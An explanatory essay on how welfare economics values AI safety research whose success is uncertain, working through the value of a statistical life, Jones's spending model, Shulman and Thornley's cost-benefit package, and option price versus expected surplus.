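# Valuing AI safety research when its chance of success is uncertain

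## What is being valued, and what is uncertain about it?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It includes work on alignment (making even very capable systems do what people intend) and interpretability (explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour). Many researchers worry most about a catastrophe that kills much or all of humanity. Welfare economists, who judge policies by how much better or worse off they leave people, have standard tools for putting a money value on protection from danger, and regulators use these tools for road safety and air pollution. Applying them to a package of AI safety research (the "programme" from here on) is harder because nobody knows beforehand whether the research will work.

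The funder pays now and can see the cost in a budget. Shulman and Thornley suggest in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that AI safety and governance work might cost the US government up to $10 billion over a decade. The benefits may arrive years later or never. A research team can spend its whole grant and publish good papers without reducing the danger. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who has modelled how much society should spend on reducing this kind of risk, told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the right amount but that it was far above present spending. Gilson lists the unknowns that make the amount hard to determine: how large the risk is, how soon it could arrive, and how well efforts to reduce it would work.

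### Putting a value on a smaller risk

The basic measure is willingness to pay, which is the largest sum a person could give up in exchange for a change and, in their own judgment, be no worse off. If someone would pay at most $100 extra for a slightly safer car, the added safety is worth $100 to them. Cost-benefit analysis adds up these sums for everyone affected and compares the total with the cost.

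Economists usually express willingness to pay for a lower risk of death as an amount per death avoided, called the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that means one fewer death on average, and the $10 million they would pay in total is the value of a statistical life. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. The figure also changes with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*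 (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025.

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. EPA rules typically cut a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and paying for that much safety leaves most of a household's budget intact. Catastrophic risks can be larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) multiplies $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death and gets $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's US output per head. People could spread such a payment over many years, but at this scale an analysis still needs to account for the fact that each further dollar given up hurts more than the last.

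Economists use utility, a number assigned to each level of consumption that rises more slowly as consumption grows. When the outcome is uncertain, a person's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility explains why most people would refuse to bet half their salary on a fair coin toss. Losing half a salary would take away more utility than gaining half would add.

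The value people place on an uncertain improvement can also depend on whether they value it before they know how things turned out (ex ante) or afterward (ex post). The textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* (2017) mentions a lake restocked with game fish, where bad weather or a chemical spill may undo the improvement. An angler could value the restocking ex ante, while a spill is still possible, or ex post, after seeing whether the fish survive. The two values can differ even on average, so economists have a separate measure, the option price, for what people would pay before they know the outcome.

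Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other inputs, and calculated the best level of spending in each. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and in about a third of the runs the best level was zero. Each run treats its inputs as known, but a government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which inputs are correct. The best level for a government in that position is not, in general, the average of the best levels across the runs.

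### Three unknowns

People who doubt that safety research is worth its cost may be doubting quite different things. One is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody funds the programme. Another is the success probability, written *p*: the chance, judged before funding, that the programme succeeds. There is also the size of the reduction, meaning how far the probability of catastrophe falls if it does succeed. Multiplied together they give the fall in risk that the funder can expect:

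expected fall in risk = baseline risk × share of it that success removes × *p*

Funders with very different beliefs can arrive at the same expected reduction in risk. Suppose one funder puts the baseline risk at 1 percent, thinks success would halve it, and gives the programme a 1 in 5 chance of success. The expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points. A second funder puts the baseline at 10 percent, thinks success would remove only a tenth of it, and gives the programme a 1 in 10 chance, which also gives 0.1 percentage points. The two would pay the same amount for the programme, although they disagree on all three estimates. A new study of how often research programmes succeed could lead them to value it differently, even if neither changed their view of how dangerous AI is.

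The baseline alone varies widely between sources. Jones takes 1 percent as a fairly conservative starting point, and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an AI developer should divide its computing power, using baselines of 75 and 25 percent. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, so neither figure is an estimate of the actual danger.

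The same model helps show why the baseline risk and the productivity of safety research need separate treatment. Gan moves computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in the first case and from 25 to 14 percent in the second. The first fall is larger in percentage points (24 against 11) but smaller as a share of the starting risk (a bit under a third against 44 percent). The model represents catastrophe as a monthly hazard that accumulates over time, and a short calculation shows that the accumulated hazard falls by roughly half in both cases. Safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of research lowers the risk, is therefore nearly the same in both, and the results differ because the starting risk differs.

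Jones also separates the size of the risk from how much spending can reduce it. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent without mitigation. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's worth of GDP would remove half of the removable part. Within any one case, though, spending always reduces the risk by the stated amount. Jones does not include a probability of success, which is needed to value a programme that may fail.

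### Success is a change

To explain what it means for a programme to work, Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours, in which each uncertain feature occurs as often as the evidence suggests it should. They claim that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing under $400 billion over a decade, would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. This figure combines all three unknowns, and they defend it as a plausible low bar without deriving it from separate estimates of each. It does make the right comparison, because it counts only worlds where the catastrophe would have happened without the package and does not happen with it.

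Among 1,000 worlds with a baseline risk of 1 percent, 10 would suffer a catastrophe without the programme, and 5 would if the programme succeeded and halved the risk. In the 990 worlds that would have avoided catastrophe anyway, researchers could easily take credit for safety they did not produce. A decade without disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the research worked. Success here means that the risk fell, so whether the programme succeeds is a separate uncertainty from whether a catastrophe happens. Even if the programme succeeds, there is a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and if it fails, there is still a 99 percent chance that none happens.

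The comparison also has to include what others would do without the funding. If a developer's own staff would have found the same technique four months later, the funder has only brought it forward by four months. Jones's 1 percent is the risk with no mitigation effort at all. Some safety work will go on regardless, so the baseline risk for one more programme is presumably somewhat lower than 1 percent.

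Treating success as yes-or-no is a simplification. Real research might remove a tenth of the risk, or most of it, or arrive after developers have released the systems it was meant for. The simplification matters little if the funder accepts a single probability for each outcome and pays a fixed sum whatever happens, because expected utility then depends only on the average reduction in risk. For example, an even chance of halving a 1 percent risk has the same value as the certainty of cutting it by a quarter. The simplification matters more if the research could backfire. Gan allows for safety work that also speeds up the development of more capable systems, and a model in which failure changes nothing cannot represent an outcome worse than doing nothing.

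### Known and unknown urns

A success probability can rest on much evidence or very little, and economists usually explain the difference with urns. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* describes the standard set-up. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player picks an urn, bets on a colour, and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out.

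Everyone agrees that the chance of drawing red from the first urn is one half. This is risk, uncertainty for which people accept a single probability. The second urn could hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, so the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 1. This is ambiguity, where there is a set of possible probabilities and no reason to pick one over the others. Information can narrow the set without removing the ambiguity. If someone trustworthy looked inside and reported between 40 and 60 red balls, the range would be 0.4 to 0.6, but there would still be no reason to pick one probability within it.

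Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that in situations of this kind many reasonable people make choices from which no probabilities can be inferred. They often prefer the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. No single probability fits both choices, because someone who thinks red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn must think black has more than an even chance, and should be glad to bet on black there. People still disagree about whether the preference is a mistake.

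The third term, Knightian uncertainty, comes from the economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. He thought measurement generally fails when a situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar cases from which to take a frequency. An example is a sealed container of a kind nobody has ever opened, which may not even contain balls. Today, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty to which nobody can defensibly assign a probability. Its usual formal model is ambiguity, in which economists use a set of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, instead of a single number. Knight granted that a person facing one isolated case will still form an estimate such as "three chances in ten" and act on it much as on any other probability, so having an estimate does not show that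 one can defend it.

Safety programmes vary in how well their chance of success is known. A funder with records of many similar projects is roughly in the position of the player at the first urn. A funder backing the first attempt to control a type of system that does not exist yet is closer to the case of the sealed container. The baseline risk can also be ambiguous, as the gap between 1 and 75 percent suggests, but it is simplest to hold it fixed and vary only the success probability.

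### A worked example

One example, adapted from Jones, can carry the numbers from here on. A person consumes 1 unit a year. The rest of their life is worth 180 years of consumption to them, which is roughly what Jones gets by dividing $10 million by annual US consumption of $56,000 a head. The baseline risk of a catastrophe that would kill them is 1 percent. If the programme succeeds the risk falls to 0.5 percent, and if it fails the risk stays where it was. Certain success is then worth

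180 × 0.005 = 0.9

This 0.9 is an amount of utility, on a scale where a small payment costs its own amount. Large payments cost more than that. The utility of consuming *c* in a year is a constant minus 1/*c*, which is one of the standard forms and the one Jones uses. A person who pays *g* out of a single year's consumption has 1 − *g* left, and the constant cancels when we compare before and after, so the payment costs them

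1/(1 − *g*) − 1

Paying 0.01 costs 0.0101, paying 0.1 costs about 0.11, paying 0.5 costs 1, and paying 0.9 costs 9. So although certain success is worth 0.9, the person would not give up nine tenths of a year's consumption for it, because the cost would be ten times the benefit. Even half a year's consumption is slightly too much.

The same function measures how much the person dislikes gambles. If a coin toss decides whether they consume 1 unit this year or 0.5, their average consumption is 0.75 units. Their average utility is the constant minus 1.5, which is what they would get from consuming two thirds of a unit for sure. They would therefore give up as much as about 0.08 units of average consumption to avoid the uncertainty.

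These inputs illustrate the method and are not estimates. If the baseline risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, certain success would be worth 9 instead of 0.9. The example leaves out when the catastrophe might happen, the value of people not yet born, and any good AI may do. It also does not include a value for *p*, the quantity the funder finds hardest to defend.

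## What would the research be worth if its chance of success were known?

Suppose everyone accepts that the programme in the worked example has a 1 in 5 chance of success, so *p* = 0.2. Certain success was worth 0.9 in utility, so the programme is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in expected utility. With annual consumption of $56,000, that is about $10,000 a person. If the programme costs each person 1 percent of a year's consumption ($560), they lose 0.0101 in utility, and the benefit is nearly 18 times the cost. If *p* were 0.1, the benefit would also be half as large.

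A funder who knows *p* can therefore value the research easily, provided they also know what the programme costs and how much risk success removes. The example assumed both. Economists who have tried to use realistic numbers for them mostly conclude that society should spend far more than it does, but their methods differ, and some are less reliable than others.

### How large should the budget be?

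In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year makes sense in most of the cases he considers. The paper is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and his March 2025 draft shows the calculations.

A typical person has income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. The first period lasts *T* years, with a baseline of ten. At the end of it a catastrophe may kill everyone, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as spending rises. Anyone who survives goes on to a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

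u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here u is the utility of consumption in the first period, and β discounts the future by about 1 percent a year. At the best level of spending, one more dollar must cost exactly as much utility as it brings in:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the utility lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the drop in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future. Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it so that the share of income spent on safety, *s*, depends on three factors:

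*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk is what remains at the chosen level of spending, and the value of life is measured in years of current consumption. Multiplying values he regards as low (an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180 years) gives 0.018, or roughly 1.8 percent of GDP.

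That shortcut treats effectiveness as a fixed number, whereas the first billion dollars of research probably achieves more than the hundredth. The full model has a formula for this:

δ(*x*) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−*kx*)], with *k* = −*T* × ln(1 − ξ)

δ₀ is the baseline risk, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove. With the baseline values from before (δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are each one half), spending one year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent.

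With these inputs the best budget comes out at 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
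| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 |
| Catastrophe possible after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Catastrophe possible after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56 |

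The budget falls if research is either much less or much more effective than in the baseline. In the second case, it falls because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit.

Sometimes the best budget is zero. Jones derives an approximate rule for this from WTP, the willingness to pay for removing all the risk that money can remove. In the baseline, the value of life shrinks from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because the catastrophe is ten years away and people will have fewer years left to lose. Half of a 1 percent risk is then worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending should be zero when

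ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is comfortably above 1.

The simulations mentioned earlier draw the inputs at random. The risk ranges evenly from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all of it, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1 percent of the draws and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, so fewer than 2 draws in 100 fall in between. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of draws in which the best budget is zero falls to 12.8 percent. These shares depend on ranges that Jones chose for illustration, so they are not the odds that a given budget is right.

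### Ten years of spending, one year of income

The baseline result has a problem with its units. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, but by Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The person in the model is paying more than twice what removing all of that risk is worth to remove two thirds of it.

The mismatch seems to come from the length of the first period. In the risk formula, an income of 1 means ten years' income, since one year's GDP counts as a tenth. In the value of life, an income of 1 means one year's consumption. The model treats the two as equal, which makes safety spending look ten times as worthwhile as it should. A check in dollars supports this. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and in the baseline, spending that much lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth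 $25,000 at $10 million per life.

If we count everything in single years, *T* drops out of the rule, and spending should be zero when ξ × WTP is below 1. In the baseline, it is 0.3. Without the approximation, the first dollar of spending buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less, so the best budget is zero. In the table, only the case that counts a future generation still supports any spending, at about 2.7 percent of GDP a year. Most of the simulated draws would also end at zero. The Jones slides from August 2025 use the same calibration and report the same results as the draft.

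Large budgets are justified again if the danger is larger. A baseline risk ten times as high exactly offsets the factor of ten, so the table's results for risks of 0.5 and 1 percent now apply to risks of 5 and 10 percent. Risks of 5 and 10 percent are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, and they justify budgets of 8.3 and 15.8 percent of GDP. Jones's conclusion therefore still holds for someone who believes the survey, but someone who believes the 1 percent figure needs a different reason to accept it, such as research that achieves more per dollar than Jones assumes.

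We can also add a probability of success to the model. If the research works as described with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing, we multiply φ by *p*. With the corrected units and a baseline risk of 10 percent, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP if success is certain, 8.3 percent if *p* is 0.5, and 5.9 percent if *p* is 0.4. If *p* is 0.2, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar returns only 85 cents.

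This result differs from the worked example, in which a programme with the same 1 in 5 chance was an excellent buy even though the baseline risk was much lower. They differ because the example assumed that 1 percent of a year's consumption could buy a chance of halving the risk, whereas in Jones's formula halving it would take an unlimited amount of money. So even when *p* is known, the research's value depends heavily on how much a successful programme reduces the risk for its cost.

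### A package at a fixed price

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of measures passes a standard cost-benefit test. They allow for $400 billion, but the listed costs come to about $320 billion over a decade. About $300 billion of this is for protection against pandemics, including ten years of federal biosecurity spending and a network that would check wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war would cost perhaps $10 billion, and AI safety and governance up to $10 billion, about 3 percent of the listed total.

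The calculation goes like this:

1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
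4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion. This assumes that all the costs fall at the start and all the benefits arrive at the end.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Most of the inputs in steps 2 to 5 are deliberately cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points (which Shulman and Thornley think more likely), the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that about 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only those people are counted.

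Health economists often use a less generous way of valuing life, which puts a price on a quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year in good health. At $100,000 per year, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers have used since the 1990s, the benefit would be about half that. Shulman and Thornley think the older threshold has little justification and is long out of date.

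The result depends mostly on Step 1, which is a judgment. Step 1 already accounts for the chance that the measures fail, so multiplying it by *p* would count that chance twice.

Shulman and Thornley's estimate is also much more optimistic per dollar than Jones's formula. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so $400 billion is about a seventy-fifth of a year's output. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley assume twenty times as much. Some of the gap is reasonable, because their package includes protection against pandemics, where people have a better idea of what to buy. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19, so most of the package can pass the test without showing much about the value of AI safety research. They don't separately estimate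 how much the $10 billion for AI would reduce risk.

### Paying to remove the danger completely

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much eliminating the danger from AI would be worth, without considering what research can achieve. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and faces the arrival of transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. If the machines take over and their goals are good for humanity, consumption grows enormously. If they take over with other goals, humanity dies out, either at once or later.

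The measure is equivalent variation. Take someone in the good future, with no risk of extinction, and lower their consumption in every year until they are no better off than someone who faces the risk. The share they have lost is what removing the risk is worth. With utility equal to the logarithm of consumption, growth of 30 percent a year, and a discount rate of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner get these results:

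- Removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption, every year, forever.
- If there is also a 10 percent chance that an AI that was safe at first causes extinction 50 years later, removing both is worth 93.9 percent.
- Avoiding certain extinction in 100 years is worth 92 percent.
- If both of the 10 percent chances are only 1 percent, removing them is worth about 25 percent. Across the growth and discount rates they try, it is never worth less than 10 percent.

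The first result takes a few lines to reproduce. In their units, the logarithm of consumption today is about 10.8, and future growth adds an average of 0.30/0.03 = 10, for a total of 20.8. Losing a tenth of that total is a loss of 2.08, the same as the loss from cutting consumption to e^(−2.08), or one eighth, of its level. Giving up seven eighths of consumption is less drastic than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30 percent a year grows eightfold in about seven years. The sacrifice therefore amounts to reaching each level of wealth about seven years later.

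The figure of 10.8 looks too high. Utility is meant to reach zero when people consume barely enough to stay alive, and 10.8 would put that point at about one 47,000th of current consumption. Putting it at a more plausible one fiftieth lowers the answer from 87.5 to about 75 percent. The assumption of fast growth matters about as much. Growiec and Prettner expect an economy run by such machines to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about as fast as computing power has in the past, though they call 30 percent optimistic. With growth of only 5 percent, the answer in their original units would be about 71 percent.

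The value of the research also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number usually written θ. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 in Jones's model and the worked example. When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good even unlimited wealth can be, so the prospect of a good future is a weak reason to risk extinction. At θ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would choose not to build transformative AI if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28 percent, whereas at θ = 1 the planner would accept a chance of up to 45 percent.

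The evidence on θ is mixed. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of individual behaviour that mostly put it above 1. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023), slides that respond to Jones's 2025 paper despite their date, the economist Danial Lashkari cites estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Those estimates point to a θ between 0.3 and 0.8. Willingness to pay for safety is already very high at θ = 1, so this disagreement matters more for whether to build the technology than for whether removing the danger would be valuable.

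Growiec and Prettner's calculation shows how much safety research would be worth if it were certain to work. It does not establish their conclusion that humanity is investing far too little in that research. Similarly, someone with a fatal illness might give up nearly everything to be cured and still be right to refuse an expensive treatment that does nothing.

### How much risk a dollar removes

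None of these economists has measured what safety research achieves. Jones says the argument from willingness to pay is incomplete until we know how effective mitigation is, then assumes a value for that effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of their figure for risk reduction would take more space than they have.

Research could also make things worse. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than 1,000), one commenter points out that many people working to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If they are sometimes right, part of the spending has a negative return. Jones's formula can't account for this because it assumes that more money never raises the risk.

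Lashkari asks what the money would buy. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, and a safety budget doesn't include the benefits lost through that delay. This is a serious problem for a figure like 15.8 percent of GDP, but a smaller one for a research programme with a stated cost, unless the programme's results would lead developers to delay their systems.

The best reply is that the conclusions allow for a lot of error. Jones's simulations include cases where spending has almost no effect, and Shulman and Thornley assumed a reduction in risk five times smaller than their best guess. Their margin helps somewhat, because the package would still pass a cost-benefit test if that guess were five times too high. The simulations help less, because once the units are corrected, the best amount to spend in most of them is zero. Past research programmes may offer some evidence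 on how often such work succeeds, but none of these calculations uses it.

### Is extinction worth the sum of the deaths?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, but these calculations apply it to much larger ones. The usual studies cover changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger.

For a single person, most of the gap between what success is worth and what they would pay comes from having to pay all at once. In the worked example, certain success is worth 0.9, but someone who had to pay for it out of one year's consumption would give up at most 0.47. If they could spread the payment over ten years, they would pay about 0.083 a year, or 0.83 in total. These figures assume expected utility, in which a 1 percentage point cut in risk is worth a hundred times as much as a 0.01 point cut. People whose choices don't follow that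 pattern could value the larger cut quite differently.

The value of reducing a danger is harder to estimate when everyone faces it together. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) notes that he treats the loss of humanity as the sum of each person's loss. She looks for evidence of what governments will pay to prevent extinction, using asteroids as her example. She estimates that US spending on planetary defence, generously put at $3 billion, lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that is roughly 4,000 lives saved in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's corresponding value of $7.5 million.

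At $0.75 million a life, the benefit of the package above falls from $646 billion to about $69 billion, well short of its cost. Even with the larger risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit would be less than the cost.

Spending on asteroids may be low for reasons other than indifference to extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may be bad at judging very small probabilities, and she cites a survey in which only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Her estimate also assumes that each dollar of asteroid spending achieved as much as any other. Countries also have a reason to wait for others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Developers likewise have a reason to wait for others to fund safety research that any of them can use. This is a reason to expect too little spending, but it doesn't make the safety less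 valuable.

There are also reasons to consider extinction worse than the sum of the deaths. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should fear a risk that strikes everyone at once more than an equal risk that strikes people separately, because survivors can replace individuals who die. Extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. In Jones's model, giving weight to just one future generation the size of the present one triples the value of surviving. I am therefore cautious about treating the asteroid budget as a measure of what people want.

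### Cheaper ways to save lives

Even a programme that passes a cost-benefit test may not be the best use of the money. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, save lives in poor countries for roughly $5,000 each. That is about 1/2,000 of the $10 million at which Jones values an American life, and the evidence that these charities work is much stronger than the evidence that safety research does.

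In a cost-benefit analysis, a government weighs only what a programme costs its citizens against what they would pay for the safety they get. Spending $5,000 abroad does little to reduce those citizens' own risk of death, so the natural comparison is with other ways the government protects them. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations do.

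A foundation that can spend its money anywhere has no such reason to count only Americans. Counting everyone also lowers the safety package's cost per life saved, because a catastrophe would kill people in every country. If the package costs $400 billion and cuts the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 per life. Both figures are still above $5,000.

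The AI portion could be much better or worse than the package as a whole. To match $5,000 a life, its $10 billion would have to save 2 million people in expectation, which means lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. A donor could accept a smaller reduction if they also care about the future generations that extinction would prevent, or if they think the best global health charities couldn't spend another $10 billion and still save lives at that price.

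## What should people pay before they know whether it will work?

With a 1 in 5 chance of success, the programme in the worked example is worth 0.18 in expected utility. To raise money for it, a funder has to charge people, and the amount they would agree to pay depends on whether they owe it regardless of the outcome or only if the research works.

If everyone pays the same amount out of one year's consumption whether or not the programme succeeds, a person would accept a bill of up to 15.3 percent of that year's consumption, or about $8,500. If they pay out of the same year's consumption only when the programme succeeds, they would agree to as much as 47.4 percent. But the funder has only a 1 in 5 chance of collecting that, so the average payment is 9.5 percent, or about $5,300.

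The option price is the largest fixed payment people would agree to before they know the outcome. The expected surplus is the average of the largest payments they would make once they knew the outcome. Option value is the option price minus the expected surplus. It differs from quasi-option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Working out the option price

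The option price is the payment *g* that leaves a person's expected utility exactly where it would be without the programme. If u is the utility of consumption this year, then

*p* × [u(1 − *g*) + 0.9] + (1 − *p*) × u(1 − *g*) = u(1)

The left side is what the person can expect if they pay and the programme goes ahead. They have 1 − *g* left to consume either way, and success adds 0.9. Since u(1 − *g*) appears in both terms, the equation simplifies to

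u(1) − u(1 − *g*) = 0.9*p*

In words, the payment should cost as much utility as the programme can be expected to bring. In the example utility is a constant minus 1/*c*, so this becomes 1/(1 − *g*) − 1 = 0.9*p*, and the solution is

option price = 0.9*p* / (1 + 0.9*p*)

If the person knew the programme had succeeded, they would pay 0.9/1.9 = 0.474, which is the same formula with *p* equal to 1. If they knew it had failed, they would pay nothing, so the expected surplus is 0.474*p*.

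| Success probability | Expected utility gain | Option price | Expected surplus | Option price ÷ expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.095 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 1.82 |

The gap between the option price and the expected surplus is widest, at about 0.075, when *p* is a little above 0.4. The proportional gap keeps growing as success becomes less likely, and when success is very unlikely the option price is almost 1.9 times the expected surplus. The choice of measure therefore matters most for research that probably won't work. At *p* = 0.2, a programme that cost each person 12 percent of a year's consumption would be worth buying by the option price but far too expensive by the expected surplus.

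The second column shows the figure a funder gets by treating utility as if it were money, roughly as an analyst does when multiplying expected deaths avoided by the value of a statistical life. This figure overstates what people would pay by 18 percent at *p* = 0.2 and by very little at *p* = 0.05.

### Why the fixed bill raises more

Both payments reduce the person's expected utility by the same amount. The fixed payment of 0.153 of a year's consumption lowers utility by 0.18 for certain, while the payment of 0.474, collected only if the research works, lowers it by 0.9 with a probability of 1 in 5. The fixed payment raises more money on average because each further dollar given up lowers utility more than the last. Giving up the 47th hundredth of a year's consumption lowers utility about three and a half times as much as giving up the first, and the larger payment includes many of these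 later hundredths.

This happens because someone who pays only after success has to live on about half their usual consumption that year, and a lower chance of dying in a later catastrophe doesn't make that any easier. The result can still look backwards because the fixed payment seems riskier. Four times out of five the person pays and gets nothing for it, whereas someone who pays only after success never ends up worse off than if the programme had not existed.

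The option price and the expected surplus are nearly equal when the benefit of success is small, because even the payment after success is then small. The option price is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *bp*) times the expected surplus, where *b* is the utility of certain success, and this ratio approaches 1 as *b* shrinks. If the baseline risk were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, halving the risk would be worth 0.009, and the gap would be less than 1 percent at any *p*. If the baseline risk were 10 percent, the option price at *p* = 0.2 would be 0.64 and the expected surplus 0.18.

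Spreading the payments out also narrows the gap. With ten equal yearly instalments (ignoring interest) and *p* = 0.2, the fixed payments would total 0.177 and the expected surplus would be 0.165, a difference of about 7 percent.

An analyst who doesn't know the exact utility function can still limit the error from using expected surplus to estimate the option price. In *On Supply Side Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989) reproduce a result by Feenberg and Mills that depends on marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption or income. If the highest marginal utility is *k* times the lowest, the option price must lie between 1/*k* and *k* times the expected surplus. For the single payment in the worked example, *k* is 3.6, so the option price could be anywhere from 0.28 to 3.6 times the expected surplus. For the ten instalments, *k* is 1.19, so the option price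 is within 19% of the expected surplus.

### A park that people might never visit

The literature on option value began in 1964, when the economist Burton Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with giant sequoias, whose owner charges each visitor as much as that visitor is willing to pay. Weisbrod argued that closing the park might be inefficient even if this income didn't cover its costs, because the owner can't charge people who may never come but would pay something to keep the option of visiting. He thought these payments mattered most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that would be very expensive to restore once lost. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts the debate that followed.

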